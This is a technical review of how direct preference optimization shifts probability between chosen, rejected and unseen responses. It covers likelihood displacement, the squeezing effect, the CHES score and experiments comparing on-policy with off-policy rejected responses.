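Each fall is the largest drop in the chosen token's probability between any two steps of a run, so it starts from a peak that the token often reached only after a steep rise. In both Gemma combinations and in Llama's runs with "Sure", the chosen token finished far above its starting probability, and OLMo's "Yes" finished 0.18 above on average. The formal definition of displacement compares the end of training with the beginning, so these four combinations show no displacement on average. The chosen token's probability fell nearly to zero only when OLMo learned to prefer "No" over "Never" and when Llama learned to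 prefer "Yes" over "No".

Llama's probability for the chosen token fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the drop was benign. Almost all the lost probability went to "␣yes" and "yes", which differ from the chosen token only in a space or a capital letter.

Training OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never" is the clearest catastrophic case. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 in probability on average and was among the top three gainers in all eight usable runs. By step 25, "␣no" had gained 0.90, and no form of "yes" was among the top three in any run. Stopping at step 5 would therefore have left a model leaning towards the opposite answer, even though by step 25 it gave the right answer with a leading space.

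Other versions of the experiment show similar reversals. Without the SFT stage, Gemma-2B's "Yes" gained 0.40 in seven of ten runs after five steps of the same training, but by step 25 "No" had gained 0.94 in all ten. Llama-3-8B without SFT first learned to say "Sure", switched almost completely to "␣certain" around step 25, and had returned to "Sure" by step 100. The wrong answer lasted longer under IPO, a related loss that aims for a fixed margin. OLMo's "Yes" was up by 0.50 after 25 steps in all ten IPO runs, but the learning rate was also a tenth as large.

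The experiments show that displacement can occur with short responses and few examples, and that it can shift probability to an answer with the opposite meaning. They are weaker evidence that such an answer persists, because in the DPO runs it had usually disappeared by step 25.

### Why preferring "No" over "Never" can raise "Yes"

When the hidden state $h$ can change, DPO moves it in the direction $W_c-W_r$, the difference between the unembedding vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. This raises the logit of any token whose unembedding vector has a positive dot product with $W_c-W_r$, whether or not the token appears in the pair.

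An example with invented two-coordinate vectors shows what can happen. The first coordinate represents how negative a word is, and the second represents how well it serves as a plain answer to a yes-or-no question. "No" is $(2,1)$, and "Never" is $(3,-1)$ because it is more negative and a less natural answer. The direction $W_c-W_r$ is then $(2,1)-(3,-1)=(-1,2)$, which means less negative and plainer.

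| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token vector | (2, 1) | (3, −1) | (−2, 1) |
| Inner product with (−1, 2) | 0 | −5 | +4 |
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability after | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

The last row shows the result of moving $h$ by a quarter of $(-1,2)$. "No" has become much more likely relative to "Never", so the loss has fallen, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer. "Yes" was not in the training pair, but it gained probability because its vector lies further in the direction from "Never" to "No".

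DPO also changes the token vectors themselves. Each step adds a multiple of $h$ to $W_c$ and subtracts the same multiple from $W_r$, which always helps the chosen token. With $a=\eta w$ as before and $\bar W=\sum_z p_zW_z$ for the average token vector, weighted by probability, the two effects together give

$$\Delta\log p_c\approx a\Big[(W_c-\bar W)\cdot(W_c-W_r)+(1-p_c+p_r)\lVert h\rVert^2\Big]$$

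The second term comes from the token vectors and cannot be negative. The first comes from the hidden state and can be negative for either of two reasons, which *Unintentional Unalignment* separates in its main theorem on single tokens. One is a large overlap $W_c\cdot W_r$ between the chosen and rejected tokens. The other is that likely third tokens point along $W_c-W_r$. A third token $z$ gains on the chosen one whenever

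$$(W_z-W_c)\cdot(W_c-W_r)>\lVert h\rVert^2$$

In the example, the left side is 4 for "Yes". The hidden state that gives the starting probabilities is about (0.23, 0.37), with a squared length of only 0.19, so training the token vectors as well would not prevent "No" from losing probability.

The direction $(-1,2)$ is perpendicular to the vector for "No", so that token's logit does not change. Real models come fairly close to this arrangement. For every model and pair in the experiments, the part of $W_c-W_r$ perpendicular to $W_c$ was longer than the part along it. Since directions among token vectors often encode meaning, a large perpendicular part can favour words unrelated or opposite to the chosen one, though not necessarily "Yes". The theory also describes only the direction of change at a given moment, so it does not explain why "␣no" later replaced "Yes" in OLMo.

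### The CHES score

In longer responses, the same token vectors serve at every position, so an update at one position affects others. For a position $k$, let $\epsilon_k$ be the prediction error: a list with a 1 for the token that actually comes next, minus the model's probabilities. The gradient with respect to the token vectors is $\epsilon_k h_k^{\top}$, and the inner product of two such gradients is

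$$(\epsilon_k\cdot\epsilon_{k'})\,(h_k\cdot h_{k'})$$

Two positions therefore interact strongly if their hidden states are similar and the model makes similar errors at both. A positive product lowers the chosen response's probability if $k$ lies in the chosen response and $k'$ in the rejected one, and raises it if both lie in the chosen response.

The error terms are between −2 and 2. On two public datasets with three models, over 69% of them were positive on average, and *Unintentional Unalignment* simplifies by setting all of them to one. The remaining sum is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

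$$\text{CHES}_x(y_c,y_r)=H_c\cdot H_r-\lVert H_c\rVert^2,\qquad H_c=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_c|}h_{x,\,y_{c,<k}},\quad H_r=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_r|}h_{x,\,y_{r,<k}}$$

$H_c$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The score measures how far $H_r$ extends in the direction of $H_c$, compared with the length of $H_c$ itself. When the score is high, an update that makes the rejected response less likely will largely do the same to the chosen one. The formula has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for the chosen response's probability to fall, $g_c\cdot g_r>\lVert g_c\rVert^2$, but uses hidden states instead of gradients. Computing the score takes one forward pass over the data and no training.

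To test the score, the researchers used it to rank 5,000 examples from UltraFeedback and took subsets of 512 around the lowest, the highest and three intermediate percentiles. They trained a model on each subset for one epoch. For all three models, the order of the subsets by score exactly matched their order by how much log-probability the chosen responses lost, with the largest loss in the highest-scoring subset. In the lowest-scoring subsets, the chosen responses gained log-probability. Ranking by the similarity of the two final hidden states alone was no more useful than ranking by edit distance.

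Response length strongly affects the plain score. Hidden states in current models mostly point in similar directions, and for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of their inner products were positive. If all hidden states were the same vector $h$, the score for a chosen response of $T_c$ tokens and a rejected response of $T_r$ tokens would be $\lVert h\rVert^2\,T_c(T_r-T_c)$, which is positive whenever the rejected response is longer. High-scoring examples tended to have longer rejected responses. A length-normalised version of the score uses average hidden states instead of sums.

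The score predicts how much probability a chosen response will lose, but not which responses will gain it. *Unintentional Unalignment* derives a similar formula for any third response, but the signs of the error terms are hard to predict. The paper leaves where the probability goes in general settings to future work.

### Strings made of distinguishing words

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, assume that every response has its own parameter and that no response appears in two pairs. A policy then approaches the minimum of the loss if the probability of every rejected response goes to zero while the chosen responses keep some positive probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can go to responses that never appeared in training. Changing $\beta$ affects how fast training reaches these outcomes but does not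 rule any of them out.

This result describes where the loss is lowest, but gradient descent need not reach the worst of those solutions. If each response has its own parameters and each prompt has one preference pair, gradient descent raises the chosen response's probability at every step. Predicting where the lost probability goes therefore requires an assumption about what responses share.

Fisch and colleagues also consider a bag-of-words policy, in which responses share their words and word order does not matter. Here probability moves to strings made only of the tokens that most distinguish chosen from rejected. A short derivation shows why. Give every token $v$ a parameter $\theta_v$, and let strings of a fixed length have probability

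$$\pi_\theta(y)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_t\theta_{y_t}\Big)$$

A DPO step on one pair changes each $\theta_v$ in proportion to $d_v$, the count of $v$ in the chosen response minus its count in the rejected one, so the score of any string changes in proportion to the sum of $d_v$ over its tokens. The string that gains most therefore consists entirely of the token with the largest $d_v$.

Take "the film was very very good" as the chosen response and "the film was not very good" as the rejected one. "Very" has $d=1$, "not" has $d=-1$, and the other words have $d=0$. Suppose these six words are the whole vocabulary and start out equally likely.

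| Shift in the logits of "very" and "not" | Log-probability of chosen | Log-probability of rejected | Probability of "very" six times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.8 | −10.8 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | −9.7 | −11.7 | 0.003 |
| 3 | −13.1 | −19.1 | 0.33 |

The chosen response gains probability at first because it contains "very" twice, then loses probability because its other four words become rare. By the last row, the margin has reached 6 and a third of all probability is on a meaningless string. That string appears in neither response and was no more likely than any other at the start.

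### The likeliest output gains

The squeezing effect points to yet another destination, the output that was already likeliest. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, introduced it with a general equation for how training on one example, $x_u$, changes the predictions on another, $x_o$:

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u)$$

$G$ is the change in the training example's logits that would lower the loss. $K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly that change carries over to the other example through shared parameters. $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability, taking into account that probabilities sum to one. DPO has two such terms with opposite signs, one for each response, and each has its own $K$.

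Ren and Sutherland prove that when training pushes down a single token, its probability falls and the most likely of the other tokens gains probability. They add that likely tokens generally gain at the expense of unlikely ones, and that this shift tends to be larger when the distribution has a sharper peak or the token pushed down was already unlikely. The proofs apply to logistic regression, a much simpler model than a language model.

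Their experiments used Pythia models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models. The training data were 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and 5,000 from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of dialogue preferences, so the models had written neither response in any pair. During training, the researchers tracked up to 14 kinds of response to each of 500 prompts. Besides the chosen and rejected responses, these included paraphrases, good answers to other prompts, random English sentences and shuffled words.

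The likelihood of the chosen response rose a little at first and then fell, more slowly than that of the rejected response. Paraphrases of the chosen response fell faster than the original, while paraphrases of the rejected response fell more slowly than the original. So the updates also affected similar text, but less strongly. In the main DPO experiments, though, none of the tracked responses similar to the chosen or rejected one had a net gain in likelihood. The decline was also steeper after ten epochs of SFT than after one, which fits the tendency for squeezing to be stronger when the distribution is sharply peaked.

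To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. If the response had 100 tokens, that rise would mean the most likely token's typical probability went from 0.32 to 0.53. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen response itself from −130 to −90.

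Each top token in this sum is predicted from the preceding words of the chosen response, not from the previous top tokens. The sum is therefore not the log-probability of any text the model would write, although it is often described as the log-probability of the likeliest output. The top token at a position can also change during training. A rising sum shows that the model has become more confident on average across positions, but not whether the tokens that gained probability were the ones it favoured at the start.

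Ren and Sutherland suggest that this sharpening could explain repetitive text. When nearly all probability at each position lies on one token, sampling rarely picks anything else, and the model can get stuck repeating the same phrases. Researchers had described such repetition before DPO existed. Ren and Sutherland also warn that the model's most likely outputs reflect tendencies from before preference training, which may not be good. Methods that repeatedly train a model on its own output could reinforce those tendencies each round. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that collects new responses at every iteration, and derives a score for spotting harmful tokens before an update.

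The Pythia-410M run in which Mouiche and Bahi saw both responses fall shows the same pattern. It used Anthropic-HH pairs that the model had not written, and the full set of changes in log-probability includes a gain for the likeliest output:

| Response | Change |
|---|---|
| Chosen | −11.90 |
| Rejected | −26.35 |
| Likeliest output | +5.85 |
| Remainder of the distribution | −24.76 |

The chosen response became about 150,000 times less likely, while the most likely output became about 350 times more likely, a rise of 5.85 in log-probability. That rise is much smaller than the 50 points in the earlier experiment, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The log-probability of a separate set of unrelated responses fell by 27.55, slightly more than that of the rejected response, which training was pushing down.

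The log-probability changes in such a table do not have to sum to zero, because only probabilities have a fixed total. A response with a log-probability of −130 has a probability of about $10^{-56}$, so losing all of it would free almost no probability for other responses. In the one-token experiments, probability moves directly from one response to another. In long responses, the transfer happens at each position, where the most likely next token gains probability from the alternatives.

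### Telling the three accounts apart

All three accounts fit Ren and Sutherland's equation and differ mainly in $K$, that is, in their assumptions about what two outputs have in common.

| Account | What outputs share | What gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezing | Only the requirement that probabilities sum to one | The output that was already likeliest |
| Token vectors | The hidden state as well | Tokens that point along $W_c-W_r$ |
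| Bag of words | Their words | Strings that repeat the most distinguishing word |

The one-token experiments are strong evidence that squeezing is not a complete explanation. *Unintentional Unalignment* points out that squeezing alone cannot lower the chosen token's probability, which never falls when the hidden state is fixed. With a fixed hidden state, DPO on one pair also changes only two logits, so all other tokens keep the same probabilities relative to each other. In OLMo's runs, however, "Yes" surged first and "␣no" then overtook it, which could not happen with a fixed hidden state. "␣no" also gained 0.90 by step 25, so it must have started at 0.10 or less and was probably not the most likely token. The early rise of "Yes" is less informative, because "Yes" may already have been likely.

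Results on long responses give more support to the squeezing explanation. Ren and Sutherland argue that the downward push on the rejected response weakens too much with distance to explain why nearly everything fell, whereas a transfer of probability to the favourite tokens would lower all the rest. This is plausible, but squeezing also depends on shared parameters. The rejected response directly squeezes the distribution only in its own contexts, and other responses contain different contexts after the first few words, so some part of $K$ must carry the sharpening over to them. The token-vector account is also compatible with a rise in the favourite's probability, since the token measured as the favourite can change. A stricter test would record the favourite tokens before training and follow those same tokens.

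*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that read images, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses on which the loss is already small but the downward gradient remains large and noisy. That may identify when squeezing is worst, but displacement also occurred with OLMo's "Never" and "No", which were not easy to tell apart.

The bag-of-words account is not literally true of language models, because it gives every reordering of a response the same probability. When Ren and Sutherland shuffled the words of the chosen response, the shuffled version started far less likely than the original and became even less likely during SFT, while the original became more likely. The account still proves that shared words alone can shift probability to text that neither response contains and that the model did not previously favour.

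Likelihood displacement is an outcome, a fall in the chosen response's probability, and the squeezing effect is one mechanism that can contribute to it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats the two terms as names for one phenomenon. Llama's shift from "Yes" to "␣yes" was displacement, but the probability moved towards a token that had started well below the most likely one. If the chosen response is already the model's most likely response, squeezing raises its probability.

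The accounts also differ partly in what they explain. The CHES score has the best record of predicting which pairs will lose probability, while squeezing predicts more specifically what will gain probability in long responses. Researchers could directly compare squeezing with the bag-of-words mechanism by checking which words repeat in degenerate text. Squeezing should produce phrases that were common before training, whereas the bag-of-words mechanism should produce words that were more frequent in chosen responses than in rejected ones.

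## How the effect depends on how likely the responses were

A developer can choose a rejected response that the model is likely to write or one that it would almost never write. There is an argument against each choice, and experiments comparing the two have led to conflicting advice.

### Two opposite arguments

A likely response has more probability to lose, so pushing it down moves more probability to other responses, possibly harmful ones. An unlikely response has almost none to lose, but pushing it down still shifts probability among the other responses, which is called the squeezing effect.

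A small calculation shows how the two compare. Suppose a model chooses among four tokens, training pushes one of them down, and the other three share the remaining probability in the ratio 6:3:1. To first order, a step of size $a$ lowers the probability of the rejected token $k$ by

$$a\,(1+R)\,p_k\,(1-p_k)^2$$

where $R=0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2=0.46$. This loss is largest when $p_k$ is one third and vanishes as $p_k$ approaches zero. With $a=0.1$, the four probabilities change by these amounts, in percentage points:

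| Starting probability of the rejected token | Rejected token | Likeliest other token | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.8 | +1.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| 0.1 | −1.2 | +1.4 | −0.03 | −0.2 |
| 0.01 | −0.1 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0 | +0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

The most likely alternative gains roughly one point in every row. That point comes from the rejected token when its starting probability was 0.5, but from two tokens that weren't rejected when it was one in a million. This only partly fits the tendency described in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* for squeezing to grow as the rejected output becomes less likely. The other tokens do lose more in the bottom rows, but the most likely alternative gains less.

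Lowering the probability of likely text therefore moves more probability in total, but most of it comes from the response that the developer wanted to suppress. This is a problem only if the responses that gain this probability are worse.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* attributes squeezing to low-loss pairs, which differ slightly from pairs with unlikely rejected responses. Every pair starts with the same loss, however unlikely its rejected response is, so low loss coincides with low likelihood only as training lowers that response's likelihood.

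### A toy model with four starting points

Yan and colleagues studied the question in a model small enough to track every probability. A three-layer network receives one of four prompts and assigns probabilities to ten responses. Four are chosen responses (one for each prompt), four are rejected responses, and two never appear in the preference data. Each training example pairs a prompt's chosen response with another response picked at random.

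The network doesn't sample responses, so Yan and colleagues trained it to start from assigned probabilities, using 0.12 to represent an on-policy response and 0.02 to represent an off-policy one. When the chosen and rejected responses both started at 0.12, the probability of the chosen responses rose at first and that of the rejected ones fell. Later in the 500 epochs, the probability of the chosen responses also fell, while that of the two unseen responses rose.

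That was still the mildest of the four scenarios. The best response peaked at a probability of about 0.6, and little probability reached the unseen responses. Yan and colleagues found that the problems were worse when the chosen responses, the rejected responses or both started at a probability of 0.02. They argue that when a rejected response starts with a high probability, that probability takes longer to become negligible, so the chosen response's probability starts to fall later.

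The toy model changes something else at the same time, however. Probabilities must sum to one, so if all responses in a group start equal, the starting values must be:

| Each chosen response | Each rejected response | Each unseen response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

When both the chosen and rejected responses are off-policy, the unseen responses start out 21 times as likely as anything in the training data, and squeezing would shift probability toward them for that reason alone. This is fairly realistic, since the most likely responses of a model trained on other models' text do lie outside the data. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of rejecting an unlikely response from the effect of having a much more likely response outside the data.

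The toy model also trains on the same few pairs hundreds of times, whereas real DPO often runs for one epoch. Yan and colleagues defend the repetition by comparing each toy response to a token, which recurs many times in real training.

### The same scenarios in real models

Yan and colleagues then repeated the comparison on mathematics with Baichuan2-33B and Baichuan2-13B. The 33B model wrote eight answers to each training problem from the MATH dataset, and GPT-4, given the standard solution, picked the best and the worst. Filtering left 5,826 pairs. The off-policy data used the dataset's own solutions as chosen responses and answers from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model, as rejected ones.

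The table shows the percentage of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, on 2,000 held-out MATH problems and on 1,072 problems from SuperCLUE-Math, which was not used in training.

| Chosen | Rejected | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE-Math | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 25.7 | 79.5 | 6.0 | 46.3 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 29.9 | 80.2 | 7.9 | 52.8 |
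| Dataset solution | Baichuan2-33B | 29.2 | 72.2 | 4.8 | 47.9 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 28.2 | 74.8 | 4.3 | 41.2 |
| Dataset solution | Qwen | 28.6 | 80.2 | 3.2 | 39.5 |

Only the 33B model trained on its own outputs. The 13B model could not write enough good answers itself, so it trained on the 33B model's answers. Yan and colleagues treat these answers as on-policy because the two models share their training data. But the answers had an average log-probability of −0.92 per token under the 13B model, compared with −0.36 under the 33B model, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.40 and 0.70. The 13B model still found them more likely than the external text, which had a typical token probability of about 0.18.

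For both models, pairs written entirely by Baichuan2-33B did best (tied with fully external pairs in one column). Replacing Baichuan's rejected responses with Qwen's, while keeping the chosen responses the same, lowered scores in seven of eight comparisons. The 33B model's differences on MATH are small enough to be noise, but several of the others are large. These results suggest that it works better to reject text the model is likely to write, although Qwen's answers also differed in quality and style.

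The 33B results don't fully support Yan and colleagues' broader conclusion that any off-policy data weakens DPO. All four recipes improved the 33B model's MATH score, and the fully external pairs also slightly raised its SuperCLUE-Math score. The drops in SuperCLUE-Math came from the two mixed recipes, in which one response was much more likely than the other.

The explanation offered in *3D-Properties* is that own rejected responses lose probability more slowly. The measured log-probabilities per token for the 33B model are:

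| Chosen | Rejected | Chosen, before and after | Rejected, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | −0.360 to −0.363 | −0.363 to −0.367 |
| Dataset solution | Own | −1.431 to −1.273 | −0.353 to −0.425 |
| Own | Qwen | −0.346 to −0.344 | −1.120 to −1.433 |
| Dataset solution | Qwen | −1.284 to −1.227 | −1.145 to −1.223 |

The likelihood of the rejected responses fell most slowly in the winning recipe, but the speed of the fall cannot explain every difference between recipes. With dataset solutions as the chosen responses, the likelihood fell by almost the same amount for the model's own rejected responses (0.073) as for Qwen's (0.078), yet only the recipe with the model's own rejected responses lost 7 points on SuperCLUE-Math.

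The table also shows that likelihood displacement, in which the chosen responses become less likely, occurred only with the best recipe, where the model had written both the chosen and the rejected responses. The same was true of the 13B model. Two answers by one model are likely to have much in common, so training that makes one less likely also makes the other less likely. The displacement was apparently harmless, since the models gave more correct answers afterwards.

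Pairing a dataset solution with the model's own wrong answer is a common recipe in mathematics, and Yan and colleagues call it harmful. For the 33B model, however, this recipe raised the probability of the chosen responses more than any other recipe did, so the damage on SuperCLUE-Math can't come from the chosen responses becoming less likely. The model may instead have learned to imitate the dataset's way of writing solutions, which helped on MATH but did not transfer to SuperCLUE-Math.

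### Making the rejected responses likelier first

If rejecting unlikely text causes squeezing, a developer can make that text more likely before rejecting it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* tests a pipeline that runs SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before ordinary DPO. The usual pipeline runs SFT on the chosen responses only.

The logit arithmetic supports including rejected responses in SFT, even though DPO then trains the model to avoid them. Ordinary SFT does not train the model on the contexts that only rejected responses contain, so the rejected tokens can be very unlikely there when DPO starts. If SFT includes the rejected responses and the model fits them well, the pushes against their tokens average to zero at first, as they do for the model's own samples.

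The thesis compares the two pipelines by win rate, with GPT-3.5-turbo judging the final responses, and presents the longer pipeline as a simple and effective improvement. Win rate measures the quality of the final responses, so it does not show how much of the benefit comes from reduced squeezing. The extra SFT stage also gives the model more training data than the baseline.

As with SPIN, the protection fades as DPO changes the model. The SFT stage is also risky when the rejected responses are harmful, because it makes the model more likely to write them and relies on DPO to reverse that increase.

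### When DPO reduces to SFT

The same cancellation underlies a theorem by Pan and colleagues about pairs with an external chosen response and an own rejected one. They assume that the chosen responses come from a fixed distribution, such as human answers or those of a stronger model. The rejected responses are fresh samples from the current policy throughout training, and independent of the chosen ones given the prompt. For small $\beta$, the gradient is then approximately

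$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

The first term in the bracket is the SFT loss on the chosen responses, and the second pulls the policy back towards the reference model. In this setting, the rejected responses give no information about what to avoid.

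The proof approximates the sigmoid in the DPO weight with a straight line, $\sigma(z)\approx\frac12+\frac{z}{4}$. The constant $\frac12$ yields the SFT term, and the rejected side averages to zero. The $\frac{z}{4}$ term yields the KL term and a correction to the weight of the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues expect this correction to be positive, but it is negative for any pair with a positive margin, and training aims to make margins positive.

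The straight line approximates the sigmoid well only for small margins. With $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 10, the sigmoid equals 0.269 and the line gives 0.25. At a margin of 30, the sigmoid is still positive, at 0.047, while the line gives −0.25. The theorem therefore describes training while the policy remains fairly close to the reference model.

To test the prediction, Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT on prompts from UltraFeedback. A reward model ranked five external responses to each prompt, and the best became the chosen response. They compared continued SFT on the chosen responses with DPO that paired each chosen response with a rejected response from the model itself. The last row below comes from another of their experiments, which used the same chosen responses but took the worst external response as the rejected one.

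| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on chosen | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, own rejected | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, worst external rejected | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

AlpacaEval 2 measures win rate on open-ended instructions, adjusted for response length. The other benchmarks test general knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness and school mathematics. SFT and DPO with the model's own responses as the rejected ones differ by less than 2 points on every benchmark. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, they differ by at most 0.6 points. These results fit the theorem, though similar benchmark scores don't prove that the two models have similar distributions.

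The last row complicates the conclusion that only chosen responses matter. Using poor external answers as the rejected responses gave better results than using the model's own on four of the five benchmarks. It also improved general knowledge and instruction following, which the other two methods left almost unchanged. The model can evidently learn something from off-policy rejected responses that it does not learn from SFT on the chosen ones.

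*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the DPO loss into its chosen and rejected parts and reaches a compatible result. Its experiments use fixed preference pairs and treat the final model's own answers as the endpoint of training. On prompts resembling the training data, it was mainly the chosen part that moved the model towards that endpoint, and the rejected part had no clear effect. On unfamiliar prompts, the rejected part helped shape the endpoint later in training. The paper suggests that this could be why DPO generalises better than SFT.

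Pan and colleagues also varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately on UltraFeedback. When the best response was always chosen, changing the rejected one moved the AlpacaEval score between 33.6 and 36.5. When the worst response was always rejected, changing the chosen one moved it between 25.8 and 36.5. Quality was measured by a reward model, so the experiment shows that the chosen response's quality matters more, but not how the likelihood of either response affects the result.

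### Two stages of training

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM Alignment?*, compared pairs written entirely by the model with pairs written entirely by others. The own pairs consisted of two samples per prompt. The external pairs came from UltraFeedback and used the same prompts. The ranking model PairRM labelled both datasets, so the judge was the same. Each model went through two rounds of DPO in every possible order, with these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

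| Model | Start | External | Own | External, then external | External, then own | Own, then external | Own, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
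| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Llama-3 did better with pairs of its own responses than with external pairs in every comparison. For Zephyr, external pairs gave more than twice the gain of its own pairs in the first round. After Zephyr had trained on external pairs, its own pairs gave four times the gain of external ones. The three weakest models always did better with external pairs, but mostly by only a point or two on a test of 805 prompts, so the results for Llama-3 and Zephyr are stronger evidence.

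Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the model has learned little about what the judge prefers and benefits from diverse pairs. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", it benefits from high-quality pairs, which it can now generate itself. Llama-3 had gone through preference training before the experiment, so it started in the second stage. Zephyr moved from the first stage to the second during the experiment.

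To check that the benefit did not simply come from authorship, they trained Zephyr on pairs written entirely by Llama-3. These were external, but better than the UltraFeedback responses and less diverse. ("Diversity" here refers to the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair, not to the variety of topics or wording.)

| Pairs used to train Zephyr | Gain in first round | Gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
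|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Written by Llama-3 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Written by Zephyr | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, Llama-3's pairs helped about as much as Zephyr's own. This is hard to explain if the benefit depends on whether the model would write the responses. In the second round, Zephyr's own pairs were 4 points better, so likelihood may have a separate benefit.

To identify a model's stage, PairRM compares the model's responses with the external ones. A model that wins more than half the comparisons is taken to have reached the second stage. Before training, the models won 62% (Llama-3), 40% (Zephyr), 35% (Qwen), 23% (Phi-2) and 22% (Pythia). Zephyr rose to 66% after a round on external pairs. The test failed for Zephyr after a round on its own pairs. Zephyr won 58% of comparisons, but external pairs still gave the larger gain, 8.5 points against 5.5. Sun and colleagues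 attribute this to response quality, because a separate evaluation rated Zephyr's responses slightly below the external ones.

The rule also held for most, but not all, results with SLiC-HF, a different preference loss. Llama-3 fell from 28.9 to 12.7 when it trained on its own pairs after external ones, a combination that worked very well with DPO.

### How far the results agree

The stage test measures how good the responses are, and predictions based on likelihood would have been different. Sun and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama-3, Zephyr and Phi-2 gave to their own and external responses, before training and after one round of each kind. The model gave its own response the higher probability in 84% to 97% of comparisons. Training the models on their own pairs, which were likelier, raised Llama-3's score but lowered Phi-2's, so high likelihood is not enough to make a pair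 useful.

This helps reconcile the two papers' advice on pairs drawn from a model's own outputs. In the Baichuan2 experiments, GPT-4 was given a correct solution and selected the best of eight answers, so even a mediocre model could supply good chosen responses. PairRM selected from only two samples and was not given a solution, so if a weak model's samples were both poor, the chosen response was poor too.

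Yan and colleagues found that pairing external chosen responses with the model's own rejected ones was harmful, while Pan and colleagues found it equivalent to SFT. These findings can both be right, because a model that imitates its chosen responses will do worse on tasks where those responses are poor examples. The theorem also does not fully cover the Baichuan2 data, in which the rejected answers were stored and selected for being bad instead of freshly sampled.

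In another experiment, Pan and colleagues took external pairs and replaced one response in 10% of them with the best of eight answers from the model. That answer became the chosen response if it scored higher than the original chosen one, and the rejected response otherwise. The AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the original chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were worse. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. Adding a few responses that the model was likely to produce therefore helped when the chosen responses were already good, but did little to make up for bad ones.

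The calculation and most of the Baichuan2 comparisons suggest that rejected responses work better when the model is likely to write them, but the UltraFeedback results show that unlikely ones can still improve a model. None of the experiments on full-sized models varied the likelihood of the rejected response while keeping its quality fixed. An experiment could do this by using rewordings of the same wrong answer, some likely under the model and some not.

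## When the chosen response is also the model's own

Direct preference optimization may shift probability to bad text even when the chosen response is one the model wrote itself and can already produce. The argument is that such a response is already likely, so its probability has little room to rise, and the margin must grow mainly by the rejected response becoming less likely. The loss does not determine where the rejected response's probability goes, so it may go to bad text.

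### How much room an own output has

The first premise holds for very short answers. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.98, its log-probability can rise by only 0.02, far less than the margin of 10 that reduces the loss to 0.313 at $\beta=0.1$. The same is true of a refusal that the model always words the same way.

The log-probability of a long answer can usually rise a long way before it reaches its maximum of zero. Baichuan2-33B gave its own mathematics answers an average log-probability of −0.36 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.70. At that rate, a 300-token answer has a log-probability of −108. Raising the typical token probability from 0.70 to 0.72 would produce a margin of 10 without any change in the rejected response. A dataset solution of the same length, at −1.43 per token, could rise by 429, but a margin of 10 requires only a small part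 of the possible increase for either answer.

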